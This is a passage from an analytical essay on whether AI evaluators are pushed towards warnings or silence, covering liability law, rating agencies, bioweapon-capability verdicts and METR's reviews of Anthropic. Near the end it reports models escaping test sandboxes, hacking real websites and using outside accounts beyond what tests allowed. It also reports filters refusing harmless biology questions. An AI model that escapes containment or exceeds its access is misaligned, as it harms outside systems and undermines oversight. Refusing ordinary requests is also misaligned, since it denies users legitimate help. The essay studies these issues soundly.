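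Now suppose the law requires sellers to disclose every test result, and they obey. Buyers then know that a silent seller hasn't tested, so they pay it $60. Testing brings in $100 half the time and $20 the other half, which is also $60 on average. The seller gains nothing by testing, so even a small cost would deter it. If a seller that found a danger had to withdraw the product, testing would bring in only $50 on average, and not testing would clearly be more profitable.

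The argument doesn't fit AI exactly. Developers also test models to improve them, and system cards let outsiders see some of what they tested. But customers don't seem to assume the worst about a model when its developer says little about its dangers, so the pressure to test described in the first part of the argument is weak. The obvious remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure, as the EU does. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they assess dangerous capabilities, but they write the framework themselves and can promise fairly modest tests. They must also keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, which helps investigators but gives cautious lawyers another reason to worry about what those documents contain.

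Fear of lawsuits can limit what companies record about computer break-ins. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that lawyers often restrict what investigators write after a break-in, and sometimes tell them not to write a report, because the company's customers might obtain it and use it in court. The same advice could lead an AI developer to keep testing but record less, and its staff would then learn less from each test.

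However, a company that did not know about a danger can still lose a negligence suit if the person suing shows that it should have known. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, so failing to notice them might not protect it. A company is usually in a worse position if it knew about a danger and did nothing. In a Californian case about the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision, the jury saw evidence from Ford's own crash tests. In 1978 it awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

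A developer that intends to fix any dangers it finds has a legal reason to test, since fixing a danger is the best way to avoid being sued over it. Liability discourages testing mainly when a developer suspects it won't want to act on the results, perhaps because the launch is a week away.

### Outside testers

The developer is probably the party most likely to sue an outside tester. A tester that publishes confidential findings may break its contract even if the findings are correct, so the legal risk discourages some accurate warnings as well as false alarms. A developer could also sue a paid contractor whose careless work missed a danger, but professional firms' contracts commonly limit their liability to clients.

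A tester that publishes a mistaken warning could face a claim that it damaged the developer's reputation or sales. American law makes such claims hard to win. Bose, which makes loudspeakers, sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* over a 1970 review claiming that the sound of instruments seemed to wander about the room. The trial judge found the statement false, but the Supreme Court ruled for the magazine in 1984 because Bose hadn't shown that the magazine knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. This standard protects honest testers, but the case lasted 13 years, and a small nonprofit might not survive such a long lawsuit even if it would eventually win.

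Outsiders who relied on a clean verdict also face obstacles to recovering their losses. In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified that a rubber importer was worth more than $1 million when it was insolvent. Touche supplied 32 copies of its certificate, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. One lender, Ultramares, lost its money and sued. New York's highest court decided in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) that the lender couldn't recover for carelessness alone, because auditors would then risk enormous claims from any number of strangers. The lender could still sue for fraud, which might include certifying accounts without genuinely believing they were right.

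California's highest court took a similar view of auditors in 1992, though it let people sue over careless misstatements if the auditor had specifically meant to influence them. If American courts treat AI testers like auditors, a company that loses money after reading a reassuring report will usually have a case only if the tester was dishonest or wrote the report for that company's use.

The law treats physical injuries differently. In 1969 a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the shoes carried the magazine's seal of approval, which she argued had been given without proper testing. A tester whose name appears in a developer's advertising might face a similar claim if the model contributed to an injury. A tester that publishes a technical report full of caveats runs much less legal risk, which is another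 reason to avoid calling any model "safe".

Paid contractors are probably more exposed to lawsuits than unpaid testers. Accenture owes its client professional care and has enough money to be worth suing. METR isn't paid by a developer and has less money than Accenture. For both, the legal risk from missing a danger looks much smaller than the developer's.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) supports safe harbours for third-party evaluators. A safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action when they test models in good faith, even if the developer's terms of use forbid it. This would reduce the legal risk of looking for dangers and publishing them, without increasing the legal risk of missing one.

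Governments could also license private verifiers. The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let licensed bodies certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits. That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek out a lenient verifier. A lenient verifier could lose its licence, but the same threat did little to keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest. New York's legislators considered a simpler requirement for large developers to hire outside auditors. It was dropped from the RAISE Act, and SB 53 has no such requirement either, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

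### Government institutes

A 1946 law lets people sue the US government for carelessness, but not over decisions that involve official discretion. The Supreme Court applied this exception to safety inspectors in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). A fire in a Boeing 707's lavatory had killed most of the people on board, and the airline and victims' families blamed the aviation authority for certifying the plane even though its waste bin didn't meet fire safety rules. The authority only spot-checked manufacturers' work, and the court ruled that choosing how thoroughly to check was a policy decision about limited resources, so the government wasn't liable.

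Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the court set a limit by holding that officials have no discretion to ignore a specific, mandatory rule. A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family argued that officials had licensed it without first receiving test data that the law required. The court allowed the claim to proceed.

CAISI mostly decides for itself which models and dangers to test, so *Varig Airlines* would probably protect it if it missed a danger. It would be easier to sue if Congress required it to run particular tests before approving a model and it skipped one. Fixed procedures make it harder for an evaluator to reinterpret its results afterwards, but they give people a clearer basis for suing, which may make officials reluctant to adopt them. False alarms carry little legal risk either, because the 1946 law bars claims based on libel, misrepresentation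 or interference with contracts.

The British government has no equally broad immunity, but courts there are reluctant to find that regulators owe a duty of care to everyone who might suffer from their mistakes. In a 1987 appeal from Hong Kong, judges in London ruled that an official who had registered a failing deposit-taking company wasn't liable to its depositors. English courts are more open to claims about physical injury. In 1998 they allowed an injured passenger to sue an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly. The AI Security Institute doesn't certify models, so its position is probably quite different from that inspector's.

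An Italian case is an exception to the legal protection of officials. In March 2009, after months of small tremors around L'Aquila, six scientists and a civil protection official met to assess the risk. The official told a television interviewer that there was no danger. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people, some of whom had reportedly stayed indoors because of the reassurance. In 2012 a court convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors argued that the men had assessed the risk badly and given false comfort, not that they should have predicted the earthquake. An appeals court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and cut the official's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that outcome in 2015.

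Italian law could also punish false alarms. Shortly before the earthquake, the authorities had accused Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician who claimed to predict earthquakes from radon gas, of spreading alarm. But the manslaughter convictions frightened officials far more than such an accusation did. Three months after the convictions, officials passed on a warning of a possible earthquake in Garfagnana, in Tuscany, and thousands of people spent the night outside their homes, but no earthquake came. We would expect warnings like this if the trial had made officials more cautious, though a single case doesn't prove that it did.

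### Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

Credit ratings provide better evidence of how evaluators respond to the threat of lawsuits. In July 2010, after agencies had given high ratings to many securities that later collapsed, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. The act made it easier for investors to sue a rating agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly, and increased the agencies' exposure to government penalties.

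Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015). They counted a speculative rating, which means a high risk of default, as a false warning if the company didn't default within a year. Controlling for the state of the economy and the characteristics of the companies, they found that ratings were lower and false warnings more common after the act. Bond prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that investors learned less from them. The researchers found no evidence that ratings had become more accurate.

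The increase in false warnings fits the threshold formula, since the act raised the penalties for missed dangers without a comparable increase for false warnings. But it doesn't show that the agencies had become too cautious. Most bonds that deserve a speculative rating still don't default in any given year, so a warning counted as false may have been justified. And an agency that lowers its warning threshold will downgrade some companies that are only slightly troubled, so prices should react less to its downgrades on average even if the agency is as skilled as before. The lack of any gain in accuracy is more worrying, because the act was supposed to make agencies investigate better.

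Liability may not have been the only cause. The act covered every major agency at once, leaving no similar unaffected group for comparison, and the financial crisis had just damaged the agencies' reputations. The changes were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and its two larger rivals had more reputation to protect. Dimitrov and his colleagues think the agencies were guarding their reputations and that the new law made doing so more urgent.

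The agencies avoided some of the risk by refusing to let companies include their ratings in the official documents for a bond sale, where Dodd-Frank had exposed them to liability. Sales of some securities stalled because regulations required a rating in the documents, and the Securities and Exchange Commission quickly suspended the requirement. AI testers could avoid liability more easily, by declining risky assignments or describing their results without drawing a conclusion, since no law makes developers publish an outside verdict.

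If AI evaluators currently warn too rarely, some extra caution would be an improvement, even if it caused more false alarms. The rating agencies' experience suggests that liability can make evaluators more cautious without improving their tests. Lawmakers who want better tests would have to make liability depend on how well an evaluator tested, not only on whether its verdict was wrong.

### Which way the law pushes

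On balance, the law encourages in-house teams to warn, because nearly everyone who can sue or fine a developer would do so over a danger it caused or hid. In the invented example, if lawsuits doubled the in-house team's expected loss from a missed danger from 10 to 20, its threshold for warning would fall from 0.53 to 0.32. The encouragement is weaker for honest mistakes, which SB 53 largely excuses. The law can even discourage warnings when they would trigger binding commitments, or when a developer would rather not have the danger on record.

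Paid contractors have a slight incentive to warn of danger if their contracts allow claims against them for careless work, and an incentive to stay silent if they have signed strict confidentiality terms. For unpaid testers, who have less to lose from missing a danger, the incentive to stay silent is probably stronger. A legal safe harbour that covered publication would reduce it.

American and British government institutes have little to fear from the courts over either error, so the law hardly moves their thresholds.

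## When false alarms and missed dangers come to light

In the threshold formula, v_M is the chance that a missed danger comes to light, and v_F is the chance that a false alarm does. Both are probably low in AI, because a missed danger may do no visible harm for years, and a false alarm leads to precautions that make it hard to check whether the alarm was false.

### How a missed danger surfaces

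Suppose an evaluator clears a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The mistake comes to light only if someone uses the model for that purpose, people notice the harm, investigators trace it to the model, and someone publishes the findings. The table gives invented probabilities for these steps, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. It also gives figures for an AI agent that breaks into a company's network.

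| Step | Biological misuse | Break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone, or the agent itself, uses the ability | 20% | 80% |
| People notice the harm | 50% | 90% |
| Investigators trace it to the model | 30% | 90% |
| Someone publishes the finding | 50% | 70% |
| All four | 1.5% | 45% |

Even if biological misuse were certain to happen, the chance of it coming to light would be only 7.5%. The real figure depends on the scale of the attack. Everyone would notice an attack that killed thousands, but a failed attempt or a small outbreak that looked natural might never be investigated.

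In an earlier example, the in-house team stood to lose 20 units from an exposed error and had no reason of its own to warn once the chance of exposure dropped below 15%. With a 45% chance, its expected loss is 9 units and its threshold is 0.57, close to the original 0.53. At 1.5%, the loss from an exposed error would have to exceed 200 units to give the team a reason to warn. A biological attack traced to its model might cost a developer that much, but however many people die, a company can't lose more than it is worth.

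Tracing an attack to a model depends on records, which the developer usually holds and which can be incomplete. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters and also stopped the system from logging what they would have caught. Anthropic later had a model reread the human side of the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. A flag doesn't prove misuse, but nobody could have found these conversations without the raw transcripts. The developer has no such transcripts when someone runs a downloadable model on their own computer.

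The last step, publication, often depends on the developer too, especially if confidentiality agreements bind the outsiders who know. Developers do sometimes publish bad news. In September 2026 Anthropic released a report describing several cases of scientists using its models to develop biological weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. Because these users were scientists, the cases are weak evidence of what a model could do for a novice.

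Break-ins are easier to discover because they tend to leave logs on both the victim's computers and the developer's, and the victim has a reason to investigate. They have already changed one verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is mainly for vetted users.)

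Developers can also recreate this kind of misbehaviour safely. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Nobody can run an equivalent test for biological weapons, because it would mean letting novices try to make a real one.

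### Why false alarms are rarely proved

People notice the drawbacks of a warning almost immediately. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Mint's *Anthropic's new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* reported that one user posted a screenshot of Fable refusing the request "Tell me about mitochondria". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, couldn't get an answer even to "hello", and suspected that the biology in his chat history was to blame. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) described how other users' sessions stopped mid-task and the blocking became a running joke.

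Anthropic had expected its filters to catch many harmless questions. It explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while it refined them. In August it cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, though it still blocked most biology research tasks.

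These complaints proved that the filters were too broad, but not that Anthropic's verdict on the model was a false alarm. A question about mitochondria is harmless whether or not the same model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's tests had found that Fable 5 could give such a person abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, and the biologists who complained had no way to check that finding.

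Waiting to see whether anyone misuses a model judged dangerous doesn't help much either, because the precautions also prevent the misuse that would confirm the judgment. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model without safeguards has a 10% chance each year of causing a noticeable attack. A year without an attack should then lower the estimate from 30% to about 28%. If safeguards would stop nine out of ten attacks, a year without one should lower the estimate by only about 0.2 percentage points. The evaluator can say that the precautions worked and critics can say that they were unnecessary, but neither has much evidence.

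A false alarm is easier to recognise once the precautions end, as they did with GPT-2. It might also come to light if another developer releases a similar model without safeguards, or if researchers run a controlled experiment. A developer has more reason to look for its own false alarms than for dangers it missed in a model it is already selling, because finding a false alarm would let it drop safeguards that annoy its customers.

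The annoyance and lost sales follow a warning whether it is right or wrong, so they belong in B, the benefit of a clean verdict, not L_F, the penalty for a false alarm that comes to light. This matters when both kinds of error are hard to discover. If both became ten times less visible, the in-house team's expected penalty would fall from 10 to 1 for a missed danger and from 5 to 0.5 for a false alarm. Its threshold would stay at 0.33 if B were zero, but with B at 3 it would rise above 1 and the team would never warn. The government institute that fears losing access would also never warn, even though its threshold was only 0.19. Reducing the visibility of both errors equally therefore favours whichever verdict has the larger immediate benefit, usually the reassuring one.

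### Auditors' warnings that a company may fail

Financial auditors learn about their errors much sooner. Within a year after an auditor decides whether to issue a going-concern warning, the company has either failed or survived, so researchers can count both false alarms and missed failures. Geiger, Gold and Wallage (2021), in *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty*, found 172 papers on these warnings that the previous large review (Carson and colleagues, 2013) did not cover.

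In American studies, about 90% of auditors' warnings count as false alarms, because the company doesn't file for bankruptcy within a year. Auditors also give no warning about roughly half of the companies that do go bankrupt.

Auditors' bankruptcy warnings can be useful even if 90% of them are false alarms, because bankruptcy is rare. Suppose that 60 of 3,000 companies will fail, and that auditors warn about 300 companies, including 30 of the 60. A company with a warning then has a 10% chance of failing, compared with about 1% for a company without one. AI evaluators' warnings could be useful in the same way even if most of the models they warned about turned out to be harmless.

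Geiger and his co-authors point out that neither outcome is strictly an auditor's mistake. Auditing standards ask for a warning when there is substantial or significant doubt about a company's survival, not for a prediction that it will fail. The one-year limit is also somewhat arbitrary, since a warning counts as a false alarm even if the company fails in the fourteenth month.

A going-concern warning can also cause the failure it warns of by deepening a struggling company's troubles. The warning then looks correct even if the company would otherwise have survived. AI warnings tend to have the opposite effect, because if a model is dangerous and the safeguards work, no attack happens and a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

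Auditors can be sued for missing a failure and can lose clients for raising a false alarm, but an AI evaluator's error may be discovered only after its staff have left and the model is obsolete, if at all.

### The biology safeguards of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. These included filters to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections. It had been able to rule out that need for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. After Opus 4 scored better on Anthropic's tests, the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific background to develop such weapons.

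OpenAI reached a similar verdict two months later. In June it had said it expected its upcoming models to reach "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July it treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached that level, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give such help. One OpenAI employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), couldn't say for sure that the model could, but thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

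These hedged verdicts count as warnings, as does OpenAI's later verdict on Astra, which suggests that an in-house team will sometimes warn on fairly weak evidence. It is less clear that the teams would have warned if doing so had hurt their companies more. Both companies released their models anyway, and Anthropic designed its filters to block only a narrow class of questions, so B in the formula was small.

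Anthropic promised to keep testing Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. But AI companies replace their models so quickly that by the time good evidence about one arrives, its developer is usually selling a more capable one and has little reason to settle the old question. By September 2026 Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. That doesn't show that its warning about Opus 4 was right, because Mythos 5.1 is much more capable.

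### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on the 2025 warnings comes from a randomised trial that began a month after the release of Opus 4. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Opus 4 series, with their safety filters off.

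The participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks represented the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they worked with a harmless stand-in. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people assessing the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

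Four of the 77 participants with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. By this measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance, the models did not help.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. In 21 of these, more people finished with models than without. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished,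 which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

Hong and colleagues also recorded how people used the models. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

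The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. AI companies had an interest in a reassuring result. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance and kept most staff from knowing who was in which group, which left little room for bias in the main result.

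### Why the result doesn't prove a false alarm

The trial was too small, given how few people completed the core tasks. Its designers had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group would do so. At the low success rate they saw, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

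The result should still change an evaluator's mind somewhat. Suppose that before the trial an evaluator saw a 30% chance that the models doubled a novice's odds of success and a 70% chance that they made no difference. Finding 4 successes in one group and 5 in the other is about 2.4 times as likely if the models made no difference, so the evaluator should lower its estimate from 30% to about 15%. The estimate should perhaps fall less, because the secondary results point the other way. Even at 15%, society would want a warning, because on the invented harms used earlier it would want one at anything above 10%.

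An average can also hide a few people who succeed only because of the models. If the models enabled one novice in fifty to succeed who would otherwise have failed, a group of 77 would gain only one or two successes, too few to distinguish from chance. Someone planning an attack may also be more persistent than a paid volunteer, have more than eight weeks, or be better at getting useful answers from a model. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to spot a problem. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

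Success in the trial may also have been easier than in reality for other reasons. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one continuous project, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks. An attacker would face these obstacles, and a model might or might not help with them.

Finally, people disagree about how much help would make a model dangerous. Someone who considers a 1.4-fold increase in success meaningful could accept the pooled estimate and still think the 2025 warnings were right. Someone who would worry only about a tenfold increase could reasonably conclude that the companies had raised a false alarm, since the results make an average effect that large very unlikely. Even a much larger trial might not settle whether the warnings were justified unless evaluators first agreed on a threshold.

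### The judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

By 2026 Anthropic was also testing its models against a higher threshold, CB-2, which a model reaches if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, and if that judgment is wrong, Anthropic missed a danger.

Some of the evidence quoted in Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* came from exercises in which people spent up to 16 hours on a difficult problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often cited research of little relevance or overestimated how original its ideas were.

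Zvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't reached CB-2, but he doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. He also wants to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. If an evaluator never says which score would count as dangerous, outsiders can't later show that it misread its own results. Each new model can be a modest improvement on the last without any of them clearly crossing the line.

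A mistake about CB-2 might be even harder to discover than one about novices. A team skilled and well-funded enough to develop a new weapon would probably also be good at hiding it. The safeguards Anthropic adopted because of the lower threshold would also make a mistake about the higher one harder to see. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research, and Anthropic vets the organisations that apply for direct access to Mythos. If no new weapon appears, that could be because Mythos 5.2 can't help make one, or because the people who would try can't get access to it.

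## Verdicts that were later checked

Outside biology, later evidence has tested a small number of verdicts, mostly about hacking and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Some were wrong, others were badly argued but probably right, and a few remain open.

### Anthropic's verdict on automated research

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The worry is that an AI able to do AI researchers' work could speed up progress so much that dangerous abilities appear suddenly. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research because it couldn't yet replace the company's entry-level researchers. The company treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields.

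Most of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6's ability to automate R&D had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most important question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have chosen it, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" couldn't show that the risk was very low.

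Five of the 16 participants didn't give the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic messaged them to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, it could correct answers that overstated the risk, but not ones that understated it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, since in the key table Anthropic asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

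All of this could have happened without anyone at Anthropic choosing a convenient verdict. The audit managers in Blay's experiment also interpreted doubtful information in the way that suited them, apparently without realising it.

METR objected more broadly that Anthropic had ruled out too little, because AI could speed up research enormously without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people decided what to study.

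METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it also had its own test results, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic's verdict was therefore probably true but poorly supported. It doesn't count as a missed danger, but it is a bad sign, because an evaluator that reasons this way will be right while models are weak and may keep giving the same answer after they become dangerous.

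METR's review was not fully independent of Anthropic, which supplied much of the evidence and could veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly but not yet doubling its pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this view than before. METR reviewed public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat.

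METR also investigated more deeply, with about 15 staff interviews and access to internal data from mid-August to late October. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

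Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

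The estimate could be wrong in either direction. In its report, METR warned that the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is. But the index has sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world impact. Outsiders can do little to check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

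Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reported. METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the whole company.

The November estimate describes Anthropic in October, when staff were using unreleased models that didn't exist in February, so it doesn't show that the February verdict was false. It doesn't clearly refute the August statement either, because METR compared Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace, whereas Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the earlier one, so AI multiplied it by about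 1.7, which is less than double. If the pace tripled and AI's share of the increase was the same, AI multiplied it by about 2.1. Both multipliers would be somewhat higher if AI was already helping before October 2025. Anthropic's statement could therefore have been true and still have led readers to underestimate the speedup.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in November that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. If Cotra is right, the in-house team missed something more important by failing to recognise the crossing when it happened, although its published estimates of the speedup were rising quickly. Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report, and then at 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher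 because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

### METR's own expectations

METR had also underestimated the acceleration. It wrote that a substantial speedup would be surprising, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. To double the pace without faster growth in computing power, Anthropic would need a remarkable increase in something else, which METR's team did not expect to find, according to Zvi. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

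Some people at METR had suspected more. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's figure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models and assuming that the code was as good as before, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagreed. Anthropic had cautioned in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa was also estimating output per researcher, which can double without doubling the company's progress if the researchers are waiting for the same computers.

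METR had good reason to distrust large claims about productivity, because it had found in a 2025 trial that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down even though the programmers thought they were working faster. That result helped METR see the flaws in Anthropic's reassuring survey, but it may also have made METR too quick to dismiss reports that AI was a great help. By February 2026, METR had newer data on how AI was speeding programmers up (METR, 2026).

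METR's dependence on AI companies for access is a poor explanation for this mistake, because people without that dependence were also sceptical. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work at four times their normal speed. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) how likely a threefold acceleration would be if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The median expert gave it only a 20.5% chance and the median superforecaster 18%. These judgements suggest that many people, whoever paid them, found rapid acceleration hard to believe, though the November estimate doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong.

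### Agreement about sabotage

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's verdicts on sabotage, the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic considered this risk "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025). METR's questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about training methods that might make its models' written reasoning harder to monitor. But METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it acknowledged that a developer determined to game such a review probably could.

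METR (2026) reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6 in March. It found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak, but was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

No known catastrophe has resulted from any of these models, but that is only weak evidence that the verdicts of very low risk were correct. A year without a catastrophe would be 99% likely if the annual risk were 1%, and still 90% likely if it were 10%.

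Anthropic later rated this kind of risk "low", a rating that rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) traces to the August report. The rating covered more capable models, so it doesn't show that the earlier verdicts were wrong. Anthropic still thought its arguments pointed to a very low risk, but it had become less certain of them.

### Tests that reached real systems

An evaluator that runs a hacking test has to be sure that everything the model attacks is part of the exercise. In 2026, several evaluators were wrong about this.

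The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which led to California's lawsuit. The break-in prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites three times. That is about one break-in for every 47,000 runs. Anthropic noticed none of this at the time. By early September, it had disclosed four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

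Outside testers made similar mistakes. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, told models they had no internet access when a faulty set-up had connected them. OpenAI (2026) reported that in one exercise the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one.

The UK AI Security Institute gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It named some systems as off limits but didn't explain what the models were allowed to do online. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In those two, the model used real outside accounts and services it didn't need for the task. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about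 an hour.

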